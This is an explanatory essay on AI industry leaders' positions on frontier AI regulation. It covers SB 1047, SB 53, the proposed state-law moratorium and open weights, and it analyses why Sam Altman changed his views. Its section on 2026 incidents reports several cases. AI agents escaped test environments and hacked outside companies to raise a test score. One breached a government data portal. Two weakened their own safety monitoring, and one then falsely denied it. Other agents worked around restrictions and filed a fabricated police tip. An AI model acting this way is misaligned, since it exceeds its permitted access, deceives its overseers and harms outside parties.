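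Strong supporters of oversight have conditions too. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding government standards and for states to stay free to add their own. These groups might well oppose a strict federal bill that cancelled state laws.

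### Four separate questions

Leaders who disagree about regulation may be disagreeing about any of these:

1. How grave is the risk from frontier AI?
2. Which form of oversight is right?
3. Should federal law override state law?
4. May developers publish a model's weights?

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and strip out its safeguards.

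Leaders' views on how dangerous AI is are a poor guide to the laws they want. Peter Thiel, the venture investor, accepts that AI could be dangerous but is more afraid of the remedy. He said that a government powerful enough to stop AI would have "some sort of global totalitarian character", according to the Washington Examiner's *The age of AI is here*. He could therefore fully agree with Amodei about the danger and still want opposite laws.

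The same article quotes two supporters of a federal framework with very different aims. Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute wants a national policy "that says we're not going to regulate AI". Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants Washington to correct a market that he thinks rewards addictive and harmful products. OpenAI also wants a national law, one that requires testing of frontier models. All three would give Washington the lead over the states, but they would not support the same bill.

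### SB 1047: agreement on the danger, disagreement on the law

California's SB 1047, a liability bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a good test case because many parties explained their positions on it in writing.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the bill on August 21, 2024. OpenAI (2024) supported the goal of safe development but opposed the bill. It argued that dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons are national security matters, and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few available experts. It also warned that engineers and companies would leave California. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

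Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle these risks, but it doubted that Congress would act in time, since it thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away. The two companies therefore disagreed less about principle than about what Congress would do. Anthropic was closer to right about Congress, which still hasn't passed a frontier AI law. Five months after the letter, President Trump rescinded the executive order that OpenAI had cited as evidence of federal progress.

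Although Anthropic was alarmed about the risk in 2024, it favored a moderate form of oversight. Before sending its letter, the company had asked for amendments, and legislators had dropped a planned state agency and narrowed the power to enforce the law before any harm occurred. Anthropic still objected to the attorney general's power to seek court orders in advance, to short deadlines for reporting incidents and to "overly expansive whistleblower protections". Strong supporters of oversight would probably count several of these provisions among the bill's best features.

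Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to almost everything in the bill. In an August 2 letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, the firm argued that existing law already banned the worst harms and that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. It also said that exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train wouldn't protect startups, because several that it had invested in had raised more than that. This was a fair point, and SB 53 later based its heavier duties partly on revenue, which spares startups that have raised a lot of money but have few customers. The firm also complained that executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed that provision later in August, but the firm still opposed the bill, which suggests that it objected mainly to regulating development at all.

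Meta and Google opposed the bill too. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, Local News Matters reported. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

Smaller organizations raised that objection too. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which support open AI development, told Wiener that they shared his goals but feared the bill would harm the open-source community. They agreed with Meta about openness but didn't share Andreessen's general hostility to new rules.

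Musk supported the bill even though his company develops frontier models. He said it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill, citing the risk to the public, according to Fortune (2024). Among scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported it, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Microsoft neither endorsed nor formally opposed the bill, according to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*.

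Newsom fits neither group. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could create a false sense of security because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with a great deal of computing power. Either this objection wasn't decisive, or it mattered less to him because SB 53 imposed lighter duties.

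### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The House passed the ban as part of President Trump's budget bill. To satisfy the Senate's budget rules, supporters of the ban then made it a condition for receiving money from a $500 million infrastructure program (Perrigo and Chow, 2025, *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*).

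Most of SB 1047's opponents in the industry also supported the proposed federal ban on state AI regulation. The ban was a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, and Microsoft, which had stayed neutral on SB 1047, joined them, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. OpenAI and Google had also argued for blocking state rules. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that when Senator Ted Cruz raised the idea at a hearing in May, Altman told him it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulations.

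Amodei opposed the 10-year ban on state AI laws in The New York Times. He called the motives behind it "understandable", since inconsistent state laws could be a burden, but considered the ban "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the ban would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

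The ten-year ban on state rules is the hardest case for companies that say they want federal rules instead, because it included none. A company that only wanted to move oversight from California to the federal government had good reason to reject the ban or to demand a federal law in exchange. A ban that long was an odd way to get Congress to act urgently, though supporters might have hoped it would. In 2025, these companies were apparently willing to accept years without any frontier rules.

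The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025, but the opposition was much weaker than that count suggests. Even Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it. He had negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on copying people's voices or likenesses. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and the ban no longer had enough votes to pass. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, may have done so by mistake, since the vote took place after four in the morning.

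The winning alliance also had little to do with frontier AI. Blackburn wanted states to be able to protect children and Nashville's musicians. A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended states' right to make their own laws. They and Amodei agreed about preemption, but that didn't commit any of them to supporting the testing or licensing of frontier models.

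### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The industry's opposition split over SB 53, California's transparency law. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it in September. OpenAI then welcomed the law as a path toward harmony with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged some thoughtful provisions but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI.

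Companies took similar positions on New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it while asking for a federal law. According to Vox, Anthropic helped write both states' laws and then defended them.

OpenAI and Meta seem to have objected to SB 1047 partly because it was a state law and partly because it was strict. SB 53 was much less strict, because it replaced the earlier bill's broad duty of care with duties to publish and report. But it was still a state law, and the two companies had not come to favor state regulation of frontier AI.

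The companies that want binding rules still disagree about preempting state rules. OpenAI had supported a ban on state rules with nothing in return, but its June 2026 blueprint would replace the rules it overrides. In September, OpenAI was the company most supportive of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical because they thought the result might let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

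### Open weights

The July letter on open models came at an awkward time. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download, had just reached frontier-level performance, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Huang argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power is also an argument for open models.

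Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but didn't ask for a ban on open weights. A strict test could still amount to a ban for some models. If a developer relies on filters and monitoring to keep a model from helping with cyberattacks, the model may be safe enough to offer as a service but not to release as open weights, because users could then run it without those protections.

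Axios called Anthropic's position on this subject a "lonely island". Critics in Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) point out that distillation is a standard technique, and that Anthropic is an awkward opponent of it after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. These are good reasons to doubt the company's complaint about fairness, but they don't address the concern that a dangerous model is hard to recall.

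Openness divides people who take the risks seriously because open weights help both attackers and defenders. If defenders can find and fix most flaws before criminals exploit them, publishing a model that is good at hacking may make everyone safer. A hospital with old software and no security staff can't fix flaws that quickly, so whether publishing it helps depends on who can use the model as well as on what it can do. The case for openness is weaker for biology than for hacking because there's no equivalent of a software patch for a person infected with a new pathogen.

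### Microsoft's two leaders

Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sound like supporters of oversight when they discuss the danger of AI. Nadella wrote that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and is under human control, as Huamani reported. He welcomes deliberate pacing and likes the idea of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

His condition is that a "handful of entities" must not control the effort. This is a reasonable worry about a plan that began with an essay by one developer's chief executive, but the broader group he wants, which would presumably include Microsoft, would need longer to agree.

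Nadella's comments don't make clear whether he thinks the law should require any of this. Microsoft's record doesn't either, since the company stayed neutral on SB 1047, backed the ten-year ban and signed the open-weights letter. He is best described as someone who supports pacing under certain conditions but hasn't committed to a position on legislation.

Suleyman agrees that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity would be an "immense challenge". He disagrees with Anthropic about design, because he thinks that treating models as if they were people, as he says Anthropic does with Claude, makes AI more dangerous. Someone could believe this and want anything from no new rules to a total ban, so it doesn't show how much regulation he wants.

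### Investors who want clear rules

Many investors disliked the federal intervention of June 2026, which held back models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but for different reasons. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga and is an investor in both AI companies, said he supports clear regulation, but "it's hard to build when there's a moving target", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the intervention "hugely bearish". David Sacks wanted the administration to return to its earlier, more permissive strategy.

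A clear law might satisfy Pincus, but Sacks would probably object if it delayed models just as much. Someone who wants clear rules doesn't necessarily want lenient ones. Suppose a law delays every new model by 60 days, while officials deciding case by case would delay one model in four by 120 days and the rest not at all. The case-by-case system causes half as much delay on average. But a startup that builds on new models can plan for a 60-day wait more easily than for a one-in-four chance of a 120-day wait, so its investors may prefer the law even though it is stricter.

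Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, told Axios that companies could try to "game" benchmarks to get around regulation. Lawmakers can avoid much of this and still give companies clear rules by setting fixed deadlines and grounds for refusal while keeping the test questions secret, as Hassabis proposes.

### Where ten leaders stood

An entry that names a company gives the company's position, which its leader may not fully share. "Not stated" means the leader gave no clear answer in their main statements on regulation.

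| Leader | Gravity of the risk | Form of oversight | Federal override of state law | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Catastrophic (Sept. 2026) | Mandatory testing, power to block releases, limits on pace (June–Nov. 2026) | States may go further in most areas (Nov. 2026) | No blanket ban, but mandatory tests (July 2026) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Serious enough to justify slower progress (Sept. 2026) | OpenAI: mandatory federal tests without power to block (June 2026) | OpenAI: yes, on the same risks (June 2026) | OpenAI: supports open models (July 2026) |
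| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Serious; agrees with Amodei's direction (Sept. 2026) | Standards body; tests voluntary, later mandatory (July 2026) | Not stated; Google: yes (March 2025) | Allowed, with the same tests as closed models (July 2026) |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | A risk to the public (Aug. 2024) | Review by rivals, with government as a backstop (July 2026) | Not stated; backed a state bill (Aug. 2024) | Has published older models' weights (2024, 2025) |
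| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Manageable by each company (Sept. 2026) | Existing liability (Sept. 2026) | Meta: yes (June 2025) | Meta: supports open models (July 2026) |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Manageable through the market (Sept. 2026) | No new laws (Sept. 2026) | Prefers federal to state rules (Dec. 2025) | Strongly in favor (July 2026) |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Human control is essential (Sept. 2026) | Pacing and outside evaluators; legal force not stated (Sept. 2026) | Microsoft: yes (June 2025) | Microsoft: supports open models (July 2026) |
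| Marc Andreessen, investor | Rejects fears of extinction (June 2023) | Existing law (June 2023) | Yes (June 2025) | Firm: opposes rules that favor closed models (Aug. 2024) |
| Peter Thiel, investor | Possible, but an all-powerful government may be worse (by Dec. 2025) | Opposes sweeping powers (by Dec. 2025) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mark Pincus, investor | Not stated | Clear rules of some kind (mid-2026) | Not stated | Not stated |

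A single line fits the leaders' positions better than the July events suggest. If each of the four questions had only two possible answers, there would be 16 combinations. If everyone stood along one line, only five would occur, because people would give up the stricter answers one at a time in the same order. Amodei takes the stricter side on nearly every question, Altman on risk and testing, Thiel at most on risk, and Andreessen on none, which matches that pattern. Musk fits less well, since he backed a state law in 2024 but now wants rivals to test models before officials get involved.

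The table has so many gaps that a pattern found after the fact is weak evidence. The pattern also doesn't hold outside the companies, among governors who want state power for reasons unrelated to catastrophe and open-source groups that share a safety bill's goals but object to its treatment of published models. Even for chief executives, the line doesn't show why someone is in the middle. Altman is there because of his company's views on state law and open models, not because he thinks the danger is moderate.

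### Has the two-camp picture collapsed?

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, wrote in *The End of the AI Binary* (2026) that the debate had set accelerationists against doomers until May, then changed "in a matter of days". His evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld models that could help unskilled attackers carry out extensive cyberattacks, and that the White House, which he had regarded as fiercely accelerationist, began to consider reviewing models before release.

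Frazier is right that the two camps never covered all the reasonable positions, and his own view is a good example. He wants AI to spread quickly and has argued for a harmonized federal approach instead of 50 state ones, but he also wants better government testing. He thinks the president has no legal power to require reviews, so Congress would have to pass a law, with expiry dates and regular reassessment.

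He is less convincing about the timing. He calls the binary "always a false choice", and the SB 1047 letters show that leaders were already giving mixed answers in 2024. The change in May was mainly in the administration's policy. The leaders did not converge afterward either. By September, Zuckerberg and Huang were publicly rejecting the coordinated slowdown that Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported.

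Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divides people into three groups: those worried about far-future dangers, those alarmed by the harm chatbots and deepfakes already do, and those concerned with business and national security. This improves on the two-camp division, but it still sorts people mostly by what they care about, so it can't be used to predict who will support preemption or open weights.

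Internet Governance Project (2026) criticizes many of the most important players for wanting to believe two incompatible narratives at once. Its example is Trump's June executive order, which praises the absence of burdensome regulation in one section and gives security officials a role in another. The order may be badly drafted, but someone can consistently think that most regulation of software is harmful and still want the government to check whether a model can break into a power grid.

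Levitz's picture is most accurate for elections, where voters and donors usually have to choose between two sides. He notes that accelerationists, including leading OpenAI investors, put $100 million into a super PAC supporting candidates who would override state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group. A donor who agrees with one side about state law and the other about open weights still has to pick a candidate.

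## Why leaders change position

Anyone who supports an executive for their views on AI rules risks seeing those views change. Sam Altman's views have changed at least twice. In May 2023 he proposed to the Senate that a new agency license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". By September 2026 OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.

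### What counts as a change

A leader has changed position if they would answer the same question differently on two dates. The clearest test is whether they would have supported the same bill on both dates.

Sometimes only the wording has changed. Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" in 2025, and OpenAI endorsed "thoughtful regulation" a year later, but both phrases are too vague to predict anyone's view of a bill from. In other cases, leaders are responding to a different bill. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and welcomed SB 53 in 2025, but SB 53 was a much lighter law, so the company could have held the same view throughout.

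A leader may also come to prefer a different form of oversight. Someone who once supported licensing but now favors mandatory testing would oppose a licensing bill while still wanting legally binding rules.

### Four explanations

Executives who change position usually say they have learned something. Observers tend to suspect that the change came from business interests, current politics, or pressure from staff and the public. Each explanation implies different timing for the change.

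| Explanation | When a change should come | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence of danger | Soon after the leader learns of an incident or test result | The leader worries less without any reassuring news |
| Changed commercial position | When a rule starts to cost the company more, or its rivals more | The leader backs a rule that mainly hurts their own company |
| Changed political climate | After an election or a change in who runs a committee | The leader defies the people in power |
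| Pressure from employees and the public | After petitions, resignations or bad polls, and on the points critics raised | The leader changes before anyone complains, or holds out against strong pressure |

A leader may learn of new evidence months before the public does, and the earlier date is the relevant one for explaining a change of position. Commercial motives can also seem to explain almost any change, unless someone says in advance which change they expect. A company in first place might want a slowdown to protect its lead, and a company in second place might want one to keep the first from pulling away.

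### Altman in 2023

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. He suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*).

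Six days later Altman went further, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. An international authority would inspect the largest projects and could restrict what they deployed. The three wanted no licenses or audits for models below a high threshold, and thought the risks of the systems then on sale were similar to those of other internet technologies.

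These proposals would therefore have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023. Altman was less welcoming to rules on existing products. On May 24 he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the draft AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

### The turn against licensing

Altman sounded very different at his next major Senate hearing, on May 8, 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's, and Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous", according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. The question was loaded, and Altman spent most of his answer on data, chips and infrastructure. But a license is a form of prior approval, and he didn't mention that he had once proposed one.

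Senator Maria Cantwell then asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. The other three witnesses, from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave, said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." But he also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation wasn't enough and that "some policy is good".

Altman told Schatz that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that regulation "could go too far". He may have had some basis for this fear. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, paraphrases him as complaining that OpenAI's releases took longer in Europe. But he gave no evidence that advanced AI had become safer than he thought in 2023.

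Mowshowitz's main guess was that Altman was trying to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes". That combines two of the explanations.

The timing fits the change in political climate well. Democrats ran the Senate in 2023, and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by calling for mandatory testing and disclosure. By 2025 Cruz chaired the committee and President Trump was back in office. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) described a dramatic shift in Congress toward little or no regulation, with companies adjusting to it. But OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before the election. The political climate also doesn't explain why Altman was less enthusiastic about NIST than the executives sitting beside him.

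OpenAI's commercial position had also been changing. In 2023 the company had the best model on the market and had just spent more than six months testing it before release, so waiting for a license would have been a small burden. By May 2025 more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI was building data centers under a $500 billion plan, and Altman told Cruz that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". By then, a six-month delay could have let several rivals overtake OpenAI. This shift would explain both the 2024 letter and the 2025 testimony, but not why Altman became so blunt that spring.

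The other two explanations fit the evidence poorly. Altman did not report that the dangers had lessened, and public concern had barely changed. In Pew Research Center surveys, 52% of Americans in 2023 and 50% in 2025 were more concerned than excited about AI.

### The turn toward national requirements

Altman's next change began before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies. On April 26, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments before going further. On June 8, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organization that could coordinate action such as "slowing frontier development when needed". In the same post, they still planned to build an automated AI researcher and thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research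 by March 2028.

Altman spoke with more urgency after July. He said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported. Huamani quoted him as writing in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This was a substantive change, because competition had been one of his main reasons for opposing prior approval in 2025. He also backed independent auditors and shared safety standards, according to Kanchwala, in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

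His tone varied. In August he criticized people so frightened of losing control of AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE took the remark as aimed at Dario Amodei.

Altman had political reasons both to speak up and to stay silent, so a simple political explanation doesn't work. In mid-September President Trump was leading the opposition to the oversight that Altman, Amodei and Musk wanted, and he called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). An executive who only wanted to please the president would have kept quiet. But Democrats wanted stronger action, the midterms were seven weeks away, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had just opened an investigation into OpenAI over the hacking. The administration had also begun to intervene in model releases.

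Altman has only partly returned to his 2023 position. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would make testing mandatory but wouldn't let the government's testers block a model, whereas the licensing agency he proposed then could have blocked one. If OpenAI supports a licensing bill such as the MONITOR Act, Altman will be close to his earlier position again.

### Altman and Brockman on staying in control

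On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman revived part of their 2023 plan when they argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that they think every frontier developer should make the same commitment.

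Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people themselves become more capable. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Altman and Brockman don't propose a number.

The proposed measure of capability is perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Testers can calculate perplexity easily, and companies would have little room to dispute the result if everyone used the same text. But perplexity measures general ability rather than danger. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack, because developers train models further after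 they have learned to predict text.

New evidence would explain the timing fairly well, since OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. Commercial interest could also explain the change. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a company that pauses for safety gains if its rivals have to pause too.

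In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority with inspectors. They now ask for less enforcement, and don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Growing fear of AI doesn't explain this change. They may think an agreement between companies is all they can get quickly. Such an agreement would also constrain OpenAI less than a regulator would.

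Brockman's changes of position are harder to follow than Altman's. He helped write the 2023 plan, then paid for a campaign against politicians who wanted stricter AI rules, and now wants limits on superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman told The New York Times in November that he and Brockman both thought giving AI control would be a "terrible idea" but differed about the risks and safeguards. A joint post by the two may therefore be a compromise between their views.

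### Elon Musk

Musk's views have changed less than his business. He said as early as 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. He had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. When he announced the company that July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic.

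Commercial interest is a strong explanation for Musk's position in 2023. xAI had no model to pause, so a six-month pause by its rivals would have helped it catch up. But Musk had been warning about AI long before he owned xAI, and in 2024 he supported SB 1047, which would have covered xAI's largest models. His commercial interests therefore explain his decision to found xAI better than they explain his support for regulation.

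Musk has changed his mind about who should oversee AI. After a closed meeting of executives and senators in September 2023, he said AI needed a "referee". By July 2026 he preferred review by competitors, with the government only as a backstop. Two months later he reposted Amodei's essay on pacing with the comment "Dario is right."

New evidence of danger could explain why Musk wants faster action, but not why he now trusts rivals more than officials. One possible reason is that he has since run a frontier developer and seen how much technical knowledge reviewing models takes. Another is that SpaceXAI would now be one of the reviewers and would see its competitors' models before release.

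### Jensen Huang

Huang has hardly changed his position. In February 2024 he told a summit in Dubai that fears about AI were overblown, and compared AI to cars and aviation, which governments had managed to regulate. In September 2026 he said that no new laws were needed.

Huang attended the same closed meeting in 2023 as Musk, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Schumer said everyone raised their hand. This doesn't show that Huang ever supported frontier rules, because a person could agree that government has a role and want nothing beyond existing consumer law.

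He has heard about the same incidents as Altman and drawn a different conclusion. If he already expected early products to fail and companies to fix them, a few more failures would give him little reason to change his mind. His business interest has also stayed the same, since slower training has always meant fewer chip orders.

Mark Zuckerberg's case is a better test of whether employee pressure changes a leader's position. Meta's chief scientist and dozens of other Meta employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown and expressed surprise that the discussion was "so filled with doom", according to Semafor. Public support from senior staff was evidently not enough to change his mind, though Meta had far fewer signers than OpenAI or Anthropic.

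### The incidents of 2026

On April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. The company gave the model only to selected organizations, to help them secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Many people had expected such a model eventually, so the main news was that governments had less time to prepare.

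On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. This was a different kind of evidence from Mythos, which had raised the question of what criminals might do with a model, because no one had told these agents to attack outsiders.

By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't find out until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On October 20 OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission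 to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Anthropic had similar problems. On October 9, it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Another Fortune article, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), reports that one model sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

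None of these incidents caused a disaster, but two rival companies had the same kind of problem within a few months. That gave any executive who had expected agents to stay within their instructions good reason to reconsider.

The October disclosures came too late to explain what Altman said in June or September, but the incidents happened early enough that they could have influenced him. If OpenAI's executives learned of the May and June cases as they happened, they had internal evidence before they published their June plans. The public record doesn't show when Altman heard about each case.

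### Pressure from employees

The clearest example of employee pressure involves political donations. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a super PAC network that planned to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to the AI industry and opposing those it thought were holding the industry back (Fortune, 2025). Brockman and his wife gave $12.5 million each. Seven OpenAI employees responded by giving more than $215,000 to a rival group that supports tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

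The employees had more influence inside the company. One of them told Transformer that at a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a response to staff on June 1. OpenAI published it that day as *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), writing that the company had no control over the super PAC's activities and that no outside political group spoke for it.

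OpenAI's post disowning the super PAC came within weeks of the employees' complaint and addressed exactly what they had complained about, so employee pressure is a very good explanation for it. But the post didn't commit OpenAI to any bill, and employees who can make a company disown a super PAC may not be able to make it support licensing.

They may also have less influence now. In October OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, the three wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and denied being the source of a leak to the press. This is only their side of the dispute, but they note that 394 OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition, so the company has many people to reassure.

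On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

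Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits six days later. The article probably didn't prompt it, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had floated the idea the week before, Constantin reported. The fears that employees described to Axios could still have influenced all three men.

### Public opinion

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on October 8, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a September Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

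These polls came out after Altman had begun to change his position, but public worry was not new. In April, Platformer wrote about a survey in which most voters thought AI was advancing too quickly. The survey also found AI rising in importance faster than any other issue. That may matter more to executives than the level of concern, because a company has more to fear from voters who choose candidates based on AI than from vague unease.

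The polls are weak evidence of which rules people want. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" about human survival might support a ban on superintelligence or only a requirement to report accidents. Public pressure can therefore help explain why a leader supports some regulation, but not why they choose mandatory testing over licensing.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

In 2026 everything happened at about the same time.

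| 2026 | Possible cause | What Altman or OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic reveals Mythos's hacking ability | Altman expects to work with governments before some advances |
| May | Employees complain about the super PAC; many of the later-disclosed incidents occur | |
| June | Anthropic calls for a global pause mechanism; Washington intervenes in model releases | OpenAI disowns the super PAC, backs slowing when needed and proposes a federal law |
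| July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked other companies; AI workers publish their petition | OpenAI stops training one model and endorses the petition |
| September | Another agent escapes; Trump rejects calls for oversight | OpenAI pauses training and pushes for mandatory national requirements |
| November | Axios reports employees' fears; Democrats win Congress | Altman and Brockman propose limits on superintelligence |

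All four explanations predict that Altman would become more supportive of rules during these months, so his doing so does little to show which one is right. His turn against licensing in 2025 is more informative because the explanations made different predictions about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially considers new evidence of danger and the political climate equally likely to drive his views. If evidence had a 5% chance of turning him against licensing in 2025 and the climate had a 50% chance, then his turn makes the climate ten times as likely as evidence to be the explanation. If both had a 50% chance of turning him toward rules in 2026, the second turn doesn't change those odds.

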